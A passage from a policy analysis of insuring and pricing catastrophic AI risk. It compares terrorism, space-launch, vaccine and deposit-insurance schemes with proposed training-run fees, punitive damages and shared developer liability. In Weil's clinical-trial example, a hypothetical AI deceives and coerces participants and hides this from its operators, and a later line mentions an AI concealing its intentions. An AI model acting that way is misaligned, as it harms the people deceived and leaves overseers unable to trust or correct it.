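| | $40 billion attack | $90 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay in deductibles | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Insurers pay in co-insurance | $4 billion | $14 billion |
| Government pays at first | $16 billion | $56 billion |
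| Policyholders repay through the required levy | $22.4 billion | $27.0 billion |
| **Government's final position** | **$6.4 billion gain** | **$29.0 billion loss** |

After the smaller attack, insurers pay $24 billion and policyholders across the country pay a levy of $22.4 billion, which together is more than the attack cost. A benchmark of $53.3 billion implies about $266 billion a year in eligible premiums, so the levy equals 8.4% of one year's premiums. Under the present law, the Treasury would have to collect the levy by the end of September 2029. Spread over two years, it would add about 4% to the price of commercial insurance while businesses were recovering from the attack.

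In this example, each additional dollar of loss between $53.3 billion and $100 billion costs the insurers 20 cents and the government 80 cents. It also reduces the required levy by 28 cents, because the insurers' own payments move closer to the benchmark. Taxpayers therefore lose a net $1.08 for each extra dollar of damage, unless the Treasury chooses to collect more than the law requires.

If a $500 billion AI catastrophe fell under the same rules, the programme would cover only the first $100 billion. It might cover much less, because it reinsures only what insurers have agreed to cover. Webel notes that most commercial policies outside workers' compensation exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological harm, and those exclusions would probably limit the government's payments too. Terrorists who used an AI model to make a biological weapon could therefore cause enormous harm that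 was mostly uninsured.

### Who has a reason to be careful

TRIA shares terrorism losses between the government and insurers. It has no deductible or co-insurance for the party whose conduct creates the risk, because terrorists don't buy the insurance. An AI scheme copied from TRIA would also have none for developers.

If Congress did copy it, a large insurer with $10 billion in eligible premiums that sold a developer a $300 million policy would have a $2 billion deductible. If this policy were its only loss, the insurer would pay the whole claim itself. A specialist with $100 million in premiums that sold a $50 million policy would have a deductible of only $20 million. It would pay that plus 20% of the remaining $30 million, or $26 million in all, and the government would pay $24 million. The specialist would have about half as much reason to inspect the developer as it would without public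 reinsurance.

In either case, the developer would pay its own policy's deductible and any damages above the policy's limit. This kind of reinsurance can make a developer more careful only if the insurer demands more care, for example by charging more for weak security or refusing to renew. The insurer's share has to be large enough to make this worth the effort.

Recoupment does not correct this. If the $40 billion loss had been an AI accident, a developer that paid $10 million a year for eligible policies would owe a surcharge of about $840,000. It would owe the same whether its own model or a rival's had caused the accident. A hotel with the same premiums would also owe that amount. The Treasury can vary the surcharge between cities and rural areas and between types of insurance, but the law does not require it to charge careless policyholders more.

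This is easier to defend for terrorism than for AI. The owner of an office tower cannot do much to stop a bomb plot, and guards at one building may only send the attackers to another. A developer decides how to train, test and protect its model, so its precautions have more effect on the total risk. The difference is smaller for deliberate misuse, since an attacker blocked by one model may try another.

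### Cheap cover and the missing evidence on care

The federal government charges insurers no premium for terrorism reinsurance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury estimates that insurers, excluding captives, earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism risk between 2003 and 2025. The government has not paid any claims either, because no Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack. Even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing caused less than $5 million in eligible insured losses.

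A government guarantee can be a subsidy even if it is provided free. If an attack like the $90 billion one had a 1% chance of happening each year, the $29 billion loss to taxpayers would represent an average cost of $290 million a year. For attacks below the benchmark, the 140% levy eventually more than repays the government, so the subsidy is concentrated in the largest attacks.

The evidence that the programme increased the supply of insurance is reasonably good but not conclusive. Among clients of the broker Marsh, the proportion buying terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to 58% in 2005 and then stayed near 60%. The median price fell from more than 7% of the total property premium in 2003 to around 3% a decade later. However, the programme began just as insurers were recovering from the shock of 2001, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Canada considered a similar programme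 after 2001 and decided against it.

There is less evidence that TRIA benefited the wider economy. In September 2002, before it passed, a property industry group said that the shortage of cover had stalled or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states. The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 2005 that the law had "little measurable effect" on office construction or on large banks' lending for commercial building, although it added that other economic changes could have hidden a benefit. An AI backstop might similarly produce a healthy insurance market without greatly affecting how quickly companies adopt AI.

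There is almost no direct evidence on moral hazard, meaning whether insured businesses take fewer precautions against terrorism. Congress requires the Treasury to report on six matters, including the price of cover, the effect on workers' compensation insurers and the premiums earned, but not on this. Private insurers charge more where they see more danger. In 2017, terrorism cover made up 10% of the property premium for hotels and casinos but 2% for energy and mining companies. These prices reflect how attractive a target seems as well as how well its owner protects it, so they do not measure how much care the insurance encouraged.

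### Backstops that charge a premium

Britain made insurers pay in advance for public support against terrorism losses. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism there after Irish Republican Army bombs damaged London's financial district, and in 1993 the industry and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual insurer. Its members must offer terrorism cover to their commercial property customers. Each member bears the first part of a loss and pays Pool Re a premium to reinsure the rest.

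Pool Re saves these premiums in a fund that has grown to several billion pounds. If a loss exhausted the fund, the UK Treasury would lend Pool Re the rest, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this guarantee, and under a 2015 agreement it paid half of its premium income. It has paid several hundred million pounds in claims, including for bombs in London and Manchester, without borrowing from the government.

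Pool Re's premiums follow risk to some extent. It has traditionally charged more for buildings in central London than in the countryside, and it has offered discounts to businesses that improve their security. Location is not a comparable guide to an AI developer's risk, so a version for AI would need another measure. Even a crude premium would have an advantage over recoupment, because the pool would collect it while every member was still solvent.

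After riots in the 1960s, insurers withdrew from many American cities, and in 1968 Congress created a programme that sold them reinsurance covering a percentage of their riot losses above a deductible. Webel calls this programme the closest American precedent for TRIA. Congress closed it in 1985, after private reinsurers had returned. Congress created TRIA for three years but has extended it four times. Charging a premium may have made the riot programme easier to replace, since private reinsurers did not have to compete with free cover. But riots also became less frequent, and they never threatened losses on the scale of a major terrorist attack.

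### Space launches and the maximum probable loss

The American rules for commercial space launches, which date from 1988, are closer to an indemnity for AI because they cover the company whose rocket does the damage. A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires it to insure against claims from the public or show that it could pay them itself. The FAA sets the amount for each launch at the "maximum probable loss".

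This is the largest loss to the public that the FAA considers reasonably likely, which the regulations define as a probability of at least one in 10 million. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of cover for such claims, or more than the world market offers at a reasonable price. The government is responsible for up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (roughly $4 billion today) above the required insurance, and the company is liable again for anything beyond that.

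The government covers damage above the required insurance only if Congress approves the money after the accident, and it does not cover a company's wilful misconduct. Suppose the FAA requires $100 million of insurance and a rocket causes $600 million of damage. The insurer pays $100 million, and the government pays the other $500 million if Congress agrees. If Congress refuses, the company still owes the $500 million. No licensed launch is known to have harmed the public badly enough to exceed the required insurance, so nobody knows how Congress would respond.

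Under these rules, a safer launch can reduce what a company pays for the first layer. A company that chooses a flight path over empty ocean reduces its maximum probable loss, so it has to buy less insurance, and its insurer may also charge a lower rate. But the company pays nothing for the government's layer, no matter how dangerous the launch is.

The FAA can make its estimate because rockets obey well-understood physics. Engineers know how much fuel a rocket carries, where its debris could fall and roughly how many people live there. The damage from one launch also has a physical limit. The harm from an AI model is harder to estimate because users can connect it to new tools after release, and an attacker can look for the most harmful use.

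A simple model shows how much the missing knowledge matters. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of at least $1 billion, and that larger losses become rarer in a regular way. Let b be that $1 billion, p the 1% chance, and α a number describing how quickly larger losses become less likely:

**Chance of a loss greater than x = p(b/x)^α**

If the law ignores losses with a probability below some cut-off q, the maximum probable loss is:

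**Maximum probable loss = b(p/q)^(1/α)**

| How much less likely a loss is when it is twice as large | Cut-off of one in 1,000 | Cut-off of one in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth as likely (α = 3) | $2.2 billion | $46 billion |
| One-quarter as likely (α = 2) | $3.2 billion | $316 billion |
| Half as likely (α = 1) | $10 billion | $100 trillion |

With the FAA's cut-off, the estimated loss could be anything from the damage from a severe hurricane to nearly a year of the world's economic output. Every figure in the table also exceeds the $500 million ceiling, so if Congress copied the launch rules exactly, the ceiling would set every developer's insurance requirement regardless of the estimate.

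An AI law could make the estimate useful by raising the ceiling and setting the cut-off at a higher probability. With a cut-off of one in 1,000, the three answers differ by less than a factor of five, and a group of insurers might be able to cover the lowest. But the state would then take on every loss less likely than the cut-off, including almost all the catastrophes an indemnity is meant for.

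### Vaccine compensation

The American system for childhood vaccines requires much less of the company at fault. Under a 1986 law, a family that believes a vaccine has injured a child first brings a claim against the federal government, and does not have to prove negligence. If the injury appears in an official table and began within a stated time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Compensation comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25.

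A family that rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but on limited grounds. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the law bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Manufacturers therefore bear only a small share of most losses. They pay the tax, but can pass it on to the families, insurers and public programmes that buy vaccines.

The tax originally roughly reflected risk. It was $4.56 a dose for the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, which caused the most claims, and 29 cents for polio vaccine. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with the flat 75 cents. Even the original rates varied by type of vaccine, not by manufacturer, so a company could not lower its tax by making a safer version of the same product.

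Congress acted mainly to protect supply. According to the *Bruesewitz* opinion, lawsuits had driven two of the three American makers of the whooping cough vaccine out of the market, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Production continued after the law passed, which suggests that limiting liability helped. But starting in late 2000, the country still ran short of vaccines against eight of the 11 diseases on its recommended childhood schedule, partly because of production problems and companies leaving the market.

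The evidence on safety is mildly reassuring. During the 1990s, manufacturers replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that had fewer side effects, even though they had little to fear from lawsuits. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a new rotavirus vaccine about a year after its approval because a national reporting system had picked up cases of bowel obstruction. But regulators approve each vaccine before it is sold, and public health agencies recommend which ones children receive. These controls can replace some of the pressure from liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, doubted that they gave manufacturers enough reason to keep improving their designs. There is no comparison group to show what manufacturers would have done under full liability.

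Without a comparable safety review for AI, the same levy would give developers much less reason to be careful. It would also raise too little money to cover a catastrophe. Vaccine injuries are mostly separate events that occur at a fairly steady rate, so a small tax can cover the compensation. The vaccine programme has paid out roughly $5 billion since 1988, about 1% of the cost of a single $500 billion catastrophe. A similar fund might suit numerous smaller AI injuries, for which victims would otherwise struggle to prove fault.

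Vaccinated children protect other people's children, which gives taxpayers and patients a reason to share the cost of rare vaccine injuries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether the same reasoning justifies using public money to cover the risks of private technologies that do not clearly produce such a shared benefit. AI could produce large public benefits, for example in medical research, but much of its value goes to the companies that sell it and the customers who pay for it.

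### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays above that | Who repays the state | Does the price follow risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism programme | Insurers, up to their deductibles | Insurers 20%, government 80% | Commercial policyholders, after the attack | Private premiums partly do; the government charges nothing in advance |
| Pool Re | Insurers, up to a set amount | Pool Re's fund, then a government loan | Pool Re, from later premiums | Partly, by location and security |
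| US space launch | The launch company or its insurer, up to the maximum probable loss | Government, if Congress agrees, then the company again | Nobody | In the first layer only |
| US childhood vaccines | A fund supported by a tax on each dose | Usually nobody, because the law limits other claims | Nobody, because the tax comes first | No, since 1997 |

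## Charging developers for losses that nobody could pay

Co-insurance gives a developer little reason to prevent a loss so large that it could not pay its share. Two proposals would make the developer pay before such a loss occurs. Cristian Trout wants the state to charge a fee before the developer trains a large model. Gabriel Weil wants courts to award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. Both would base the charge on an estimate of the expected harm, so a bad estimate would undermine either proposal.

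### A fee for each training run

Trout's scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, would require every developer that trains a model above a set level of "effective compute" to join and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms, which a government agency would estimate.

The fee depends on how likely each kind of disaster is and how much harm it would do. Trout's description implies a simple formula:

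**Fee = sum, over all disasters, of (probability × harm)**

An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the harm, and surveyed experts would estimate the probabilities. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion power failure and a 0.01% chance of causing a $5 trillion pandemic. The fee would be $200 million for the first danger plus $500 million for the second, for a total of $700 million.

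The government would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. A typical question would be how likely a given disaster is, within a given time, for an AI trained on a given amount of compute. Trout expects developers to learn from the choice of questions which dangers they must reduce to lower their fees. Developers would have to answer the latest survey before training a new frontier model, and those that had answered several in a row might get a small discount.

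The formula works even for harms that no state could pay for, because nobody has to pay for the disaster itself. Trout accepts that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. For those risks, the fee is a Pigouvian tax rather than insurance, charging a company for the harm it imposes on others. Suppose the state values a life at $10 million and a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The fee is then $80 billion, which few companies could pay, so most would have to make the model safer or not train it.

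Trout recommends spending the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research. This spending might prevent disasters, but it leaves no reserve for victims. If a catastrophe were small enough for the state to compensate the victims, the state would still have to borrow the money.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Trout thinks it would be costly for a government agency to estimate the probabilities itself, and that the agency would know less than the developers. He therefore wants to pay experts for honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the other respondents will choose each one. The organiser can then reward honesty without learning the correct answer.

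Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score of a respondent who chooses answer k:

**Score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × sum over all answers j of x_j ln(P_j / x_j)**

Here x_k is the share of respondents who chose answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. P_j is this respondent's prediction for answer j, and the positive number α sets how much accurate predictions count. The first part of the score, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

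Suppose the survey asks whether a model is dangerous, and experts initially think it is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If the model is dangerous, 40% of them will find warning signs in their own work, compared with 10% if it is safe.

An expert who finds warning signs now thinks the model is 80% likely to be dangerous, and predicts that 34% of experts will say yes. An expert who finds none puts the danger at 40% and predicts 22%. If everyone answers honestly and the model is dangerous, 40% say yes, but the geometric mean of the predictions is only 26.2%. The information score for yes is then ln(40/26.2), or 0.42. If the model is safe, it is −0.83. Weighting these scores by what each expert believes gives the following averages:

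| What the expert found | Average score for answering yes | Average score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| No warning signs | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth as long as the others are honest, so honesty is an equilibrium. An expert who has found warning signs expects to be in the minority but still gains by saying yes. Her evidence suggests that others have found warning signs too, and the experts who found none will predict too few yes answers.

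This result needs assumptions that may not hold for AI risk. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists these assumptions as a large group, shared starting beliefs, symmetry among respondents, and evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. Experts on AI risk start from very different beliefs, and many rely on the same published tests.

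The method also has dishonest equilibria in which participants score at least as well as they would by being honest, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). For instance, if every expert in the example swapped yes and no, their scores would not change. That swap is unlikely to happen by accident, but developers could agree on other ways to lie.

Public information causes a further problem. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec found that the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how others will answer, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Trout would bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey. But researchers already publish surveys of opinion on AI risk, and many experts state their estimates publicly.

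Even a perfect version of the method would reveal only what the experts believe. If they all underestimated a danger, it would still pay them for reporting their estimates honestly.

### The developers' interest in low estimates

Developers know a great deal about their own models, but they also pay the fee, so they have a reason to understate the risk. If the state averages 100 respondents' estimates of the chance of the $5 trillion pandemic, a developer that believes the chance is 0.01% but reports zero lowers the average by 0.0001 percentage points and its own fee by $5 million. The survey's reward for honesty would have to be worth more than this saving.

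Trout suggests making the rewards very large or ignoring a developer's own answer when the state calculates that developer's fee. If the state ignores the answer, a falsely low estimate no longer reduces the developer's own fee, although it still lowers its rivals' fees. Developers could agree to give low estimates to reduce one another's fees, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and leaving its competitors with higher fees. A developer could also exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees, a possibility Trout does not discuss.

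He would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, so that everyone expected the majority to answer honestly. He would discourage collusion with heavy fines and give whistleblowers modest rewards. But there may be few experts without a stake in the industry, since developers employ many of the people who know their models best.

One advantage over inspection is that a developer could report that a model seemed more dangerous than outsiders thought without showing anyone how it worked. But the state could not check the claim.

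### Tests of the method

The best evidence that the method makes people more honest comes from experiments where the average honest answer is known. Frank and colleagues asked nearly 4,000 people online to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. People given the ordinary survey reported 43% tails. Those told that an algorithm would measure their honesty, and that the top third of scorers would earn a 50-cent bonus, reported 47%. Honest reports would have averaged 50%, so the method removed a little over half of the lying.

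The people tossing coins never saw their scores, so the threat of a truth-detecting algorithm might explain the result as well as the formula does. A second experiment, with dice and about 3,000 people, supports this. The method again reduced lying, but showing people their scores as they answered did not significantly reduce it further. AI developers would have expert advisers and millions of dollars at stake, so they would probably study the formula rather than just fear it.

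Other studies apply the method to questions whose true answers nobody knows. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports promising results from Ray Weaver and Prelec, who found that the method worked better than a solemn oath in surveys about what people would pay for something. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* used it to study misconduct among PhD candidates. In one group, 31% admitted to gift authorship (listing an author who had not earned the credit), while the method's more conservative estimate of the true rate was 46%.

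None of these studies concerns rare events. People know how their coin landed and whether they broke a rule, so the method only has to get them to tell the truth. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, so even an honest answer could be badly wrong. Trout himself asks for more tests.

### Matching funds for safety research

Higher fees would give developers a reason to pay for safety research, but each would prefer to let its rivals pay, because a published discovery helps them all. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) sees the same gap in his own approach. He explains that markets supply too little safety research and that liability alone cannot correct this.

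Trout proposes quadratic funding, a method from Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. Developers and research institutions propose projects, developers give money to the ones they want, and the state adds to each gift. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the private gifts to a project, its total funding is:

**Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²**

Suppose three developers give $4 million, $4 million and $1 million. The square roots are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, and the project receives the square of that sum, $25 million. The developers pay $9 million and the state pays $16 million. If one developer gave $9 million alone, the state would add nothing. The rationale is that several supporters are evidence that a project has benefits no single supporter would pay for.

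At these amounts, another dollar from either of the larger donors adds $2.50 to the project, and another dollar from the smallest adds $5. A developer stops giving when one more dollar brings it exactly a dollar of benefit, so the larger donors must each value an extra dollar of research at 40 cents and the smallest at 20 cents. These values add up to one dollar, so the last dollar spent on the project brings the three developers a dollar of benefit in total. This is the efficient level of spending on a public good if the developers' benefits include everyone else's. In Trout's scheme, the fee is supposed to ensure that they do, because research that makes the public safer would save developers money.

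The formula is easy to cheat. If a developer divided $9 million among nine fictitious donors, its project would receive $81 million, $72 million of it from the state. Two real developers could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. Trout acknowledges both risks and asks for "basic defenses" against them. Because there are only a handful of large developers, officials could easily check who the donors were, but the developers could also coordinate more easily.

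### Extra damages after a near miss

Weil would have courts price the risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that reveals a danger of catastrophe.

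Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

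In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one victim's punitive award, S:

**S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)**

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, $2 billion in the example. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss that the developer could compensate. E_P is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. E_P is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms. When the two elasticities are equal, the victim receives 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million.

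Weil concedes, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that a company could try to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic danger almost untouched. The formula includes the elasticities because of this weakness, and awards are larger for accidents that share their causes with a catastrophe. If E_P were 0.2 and E_A were 0.6, each participant's award would fall to about $6.7 million.

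The formula leaves some doubt about the right total award. In the clinical trial, $2 billion is enough only if the developer was certain to face such a lawsuit. If there was a one-in-ten chance of the injuries, the developer would expect to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Reading C_T as the loss expected in advance solves this, because C_T would then be $1 million instead of $10 million, and the total award would rise to $20 billion. But Weil also describes C_T as the harm the system has actually done, which would keep the total at $2 billion.

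Very large awards bring back the original problem, which is that the developer cannot pay. If N were $100 billion, a developer worth $40 billion could not pay the punitive damages or the cost of the catastrophe. A fee charged in advance would at least stop such a company from training the model.

### Trout's four objections and Weil's answers

Trout thinks a fee would work better than Weil's punitive damages, for four reasons. Weil doesn't appear to have replied to him directly, but has answered similar points from other critics.

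Trout's legal objection is that such awards would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a change that affects all of tort law. Weil acknowledges that American courts normally require malice or recklessness and hesitate to award a high multiple of the victim's loss (200 in his example). He replies that state courts can change rules they made, that legislatures could do it faster, and that punitive damages exist to correct this kind of weak deterrence. Legislation could remove the malice requirement but not a constitutional limit on the multiple.

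Trout also doubts that courts will find enough smaller harms associated with uninsurable risks. Weil largely agrees that his approach would fail if these "warning shots" were unlikely, because developers would then expect to escape the extra damages, but he sees no strong reason to think they are unlikely. However, one of the dangers he wants to deter is an AI system that hides its intentions until it can do enormous damage, and such a system would give no warning.

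The third objection is that courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and without much of the relevant information. Weil answers that regulators and funders need an estimate too, and that a jury makes its estimate after a specific system has failed, when more is known. He suggests two sets of tests for each way a catastrophe could happen, one to estimate whether the model could cause it and the other to estimate whether it would. The sum of the expected harms gives a lower bound for N.

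Weil weakens his answer about the jury by also saying that juries should judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. Under that rule, evaluators could use the accident to decide which dangers to study, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers were. This is fair to the developer, but it loses much of the advantage of waiting until after an accident to estimate the risk.

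Finally, Trout expects the threat of punitive damages to be so vague and noisy a signal that developers may think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. Weil's best answer is compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that an insurer would charge for the risk as soon as the developer released the model. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect that insurers would have to invest in evaluations of catastrophic risk if the law required such insurance. But the $2 billion award in the example is more than six times the largest AI policy reported in the press.

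Weil argues against a tax on AI risk by contrasting AI with carbon emissions. A tax suits carbon dioxide because each tonne does much the same damage wherever it comes from, and a particular flood is hard to trace to a particular factory. He thinks AI is the reverse, since it is hard to estimate how much risk each of a developer's decisions adds but easier to trace an accident to the system that caused it. This is a good reason to prefer liability for ordinary accidents, but it is less persuasive for catastrophes, because his punitive damages need the same estimate of risk as the tax.

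The two positions have since moved closer. In January 2026, Weil and Daniel Reti proposed in AI Frontiers the catastrophe bonds whose cost would depend on a developer's safety score, which puts a price on risk before any harm occurs. Weil has not abandoned punitive damages, and Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February where he would present them alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance.

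### What deposit insurance can do that an AI fund cannot

American deposit insurance shows how a government can price a guarantee when it has data. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers up to $250,000 each when a bank fails. For about 60 years it charged all banks the same rate, so a reckless bank paid no more per dollar of deposits than a careful one. In 1991, after a wave of bank failures, Congress ordered the FDIC to base premiums on risk, and the new premiums began in 1993.

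Under a schedule that took effect in 2023, most banks pay between 2.5 and 42 cents a year for each $100 of their assets minus their owners' capital. A bank with $10 billion in assets after that subtraction would pay between $2.5 million and $42 million a year. The rate depends on the ratings that government examiners give the bank and on financial measures such as its capital. The FDIC can compare these measures with nearly 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2013. AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so Trout relies on a survey and Weil on near misses.

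Even with this record, deposit insurance has often charged too little. For about a decade from 1996, most banks paid nothing, because the fund had reached its target and the law stopped the FDIC from charging banks it considered sound. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in 2023, the government also protected deposits above the insurance limit. The FDIC then imposed a special levy, mainly on large banks, to recover a cost it first estimated at about $16 billion. An AI fund could face similar pressure to stop charging after several years without a disaster, even though such years are likely when disasters are rare.

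Unlike Trout's fee scale, a bank's premium can change when examiners find a problem at that bank. An AI scheme could likewise raise a developer's fee after a near miss. This would do some of what Weil proposes without a lawsuit or a $20 million award to each victim, but the state would need inspectors, which Trout hoped largely to avoid.

### If experts disagree tenfold

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honest answers, but Trout does not say how to turn conflicting answers into one fee. Suppose half of the experts put the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half put it at 1%. The first estimate implies a fee of $500 million and the second a fee of $5 billion. The ordinary average of the two probabilities gives $2.75 billion, while the geometric mean gives about $1.58 billion. If both groups are equally credible, the ordinary average is the better choice because it gives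 the expected loss.

The hypothetical example used earlier to model safety spending also shows what a mistake would cost. The developer still faces a 2% yearly risk of a $500 billion loss if it spends nothing on safety, but it now pays a fee for the entire expected loss.

| Risk estimate used for the fee | Yearly safety spending | Yearly risk | Spending plus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true risk | $0 | 2.00% | $10.00 billion |
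| The true risk | $2.30 billion | 0.20% | $3.30 billion |
| Ten times the true risk | $4.61 billion | 0.02% | $4.71 billion |

Underestimating the risk tenfold costs society $6.7 billion a year, while overestimating it tenfold costs $1.4 billion. This favours a fee towards the upper end of the experts' range. However, the table leaves out the benefits of any models that developers would abandon because of the fee, and these lost benefits could outweigh the difference. Weil's damages are also sensitive to errors in estimating the risk, since a tenfold change in the jury's estimate would turn the $2 billion award into $200 million or $20 billion.

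### If compute is a poor measure of danger

Trout's fee could also be wrong because he recommends basing it on effective compute. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute, but one has a 0.1% chance of causing the $500 billion catastrophe and the other a 0.9% chance. A fee based on their average risk would charge each of them $2.5 billion, when the careful developer should pay $500 million and the careless one $4.5 billion.

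Worse, neither could lower its fee by improving its safeguards. If the whole industry became safer, the next survey might reduce everyone's fee, but a developer that paid for better security would share that saving with its rivals. The old nuclear fee had nearly the same fault. A fee based on compute would still discourage very large training runs, which would help if size were the main source of danger.

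A fee per training run also does not depend on what happens to the model afterwards. A developer that let anyone download a model would pay as much as one that gave it to a few supervised customers. A developer might also keep a model just below the threshold and make it more capable later by connecting it to other software. Adjusting compute for better algorithms would not correct either problem.

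Trout does mention an "individualized" fee, and his survey could ask about each developer's models separately. The experts would then need to know about each company's safeguards, so the survey would lose some of the secrecy and low cost that made it attractive. Another solution is the safety score in the AI Frontiers proposal, which would draw on independent audits and on tests by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour. Compute could set a base rate, since officials can measure it before training begins, and the score could raise or lower the fee as evidence about the finished model came in.

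## Making developers answer for one another's losses

A state that charges developers for risk needs someone who can judge how dangerous each one is. A developer's rivals may understand its models better than officials or insurers do, but they have little financial reason to check its safeguards. The law student Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* to give them a reason by making developers jointly liable for a catastrophe that one of them cannot pay for. Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (2026) propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that developers instead insure one another through a mutual insurer.

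### Shared residual liability

Friedman modelled his scheme on US state insurance guaranty associations, which charge the surviving insurers when one fails and use the money to pay its policyholders. Under his scheme, the developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first. If the damages exceeded what it could pay, the other developers would cover the excess in proportion to their own riskiness. As with the retrospective premiums in nuclear power, developers would pay nothing until an accident happened.

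Let L be the damages and W the amount the responsible developer can pay. Each of the other developers has a risk score r, and R is the sum of those scores, leaving out the responsible developer. Then:

**Another developer's bill = (L − W) × r/R**

Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a developer's compute, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI products. The table applies the formula to five invented developers, one of which, D, causes an accident. In the last column, the law limits each blameless developer's bill to 20% of what it can pay, and the state pays the rest.

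| Developer | Can pay | Risk score | $200 billion accident | $500 billion accident | $500 billion accident, with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | 35 | $65.9 billion | $204.2 billion | $80 billion |
| B | $250 billion | 25 | $47.1 billion | $145.8 billion | $50 billion |
| C | $100 billion | 20 | $37.6 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| D, at fault | $40 billion | 15 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
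| E | $10 billion | 5 | $9.4 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| State | | | $0 | $0 | $308 billion |

The larger accident bankrupts C and E as well as D. The table is based on the assumption that A and B then cover what C and E cannot pay, which Friedman suggests by calling the liability joint. If each developer owed only its own share, the victims would be about $25 billion short.

D loses its $40 billion with or without the scheme, so shared liability gives only the other developers a new reason to care how safe D is. In the earlier model of safety spending, D would spend nothing on its own, because it has less than $50 billion to lose. A now stands to lose $204 billion if D causes the larger accident, so A would gain by paying for up to $1.41 billion of safety work at D each year. If all five acted together, they would choose $2.30 billion, the best level for society, but they might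 not manage this, since B, C and E would each prefer to let A pay.

However, a liability rule doesn't give A any power over how D trains or tests its models. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, expects developers to solve this problem themselves by agreeing to share safety technology or by setting up mutual insurers. Many of the largest American law firms have formed such mutuals even though they compete for clients and could buy ordinary insurance.

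The scheme also depends on courts finding someone liable. Friedman accepts that developers would have little to fear from it if victims rarely won their cases.

### When the other developers start to pay

Friedman thinks the simplest trigger is exhaustion, where other developers pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. Its solvency then "functions as a kind of deductible". He worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous competitor. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, or a decision by an official body.

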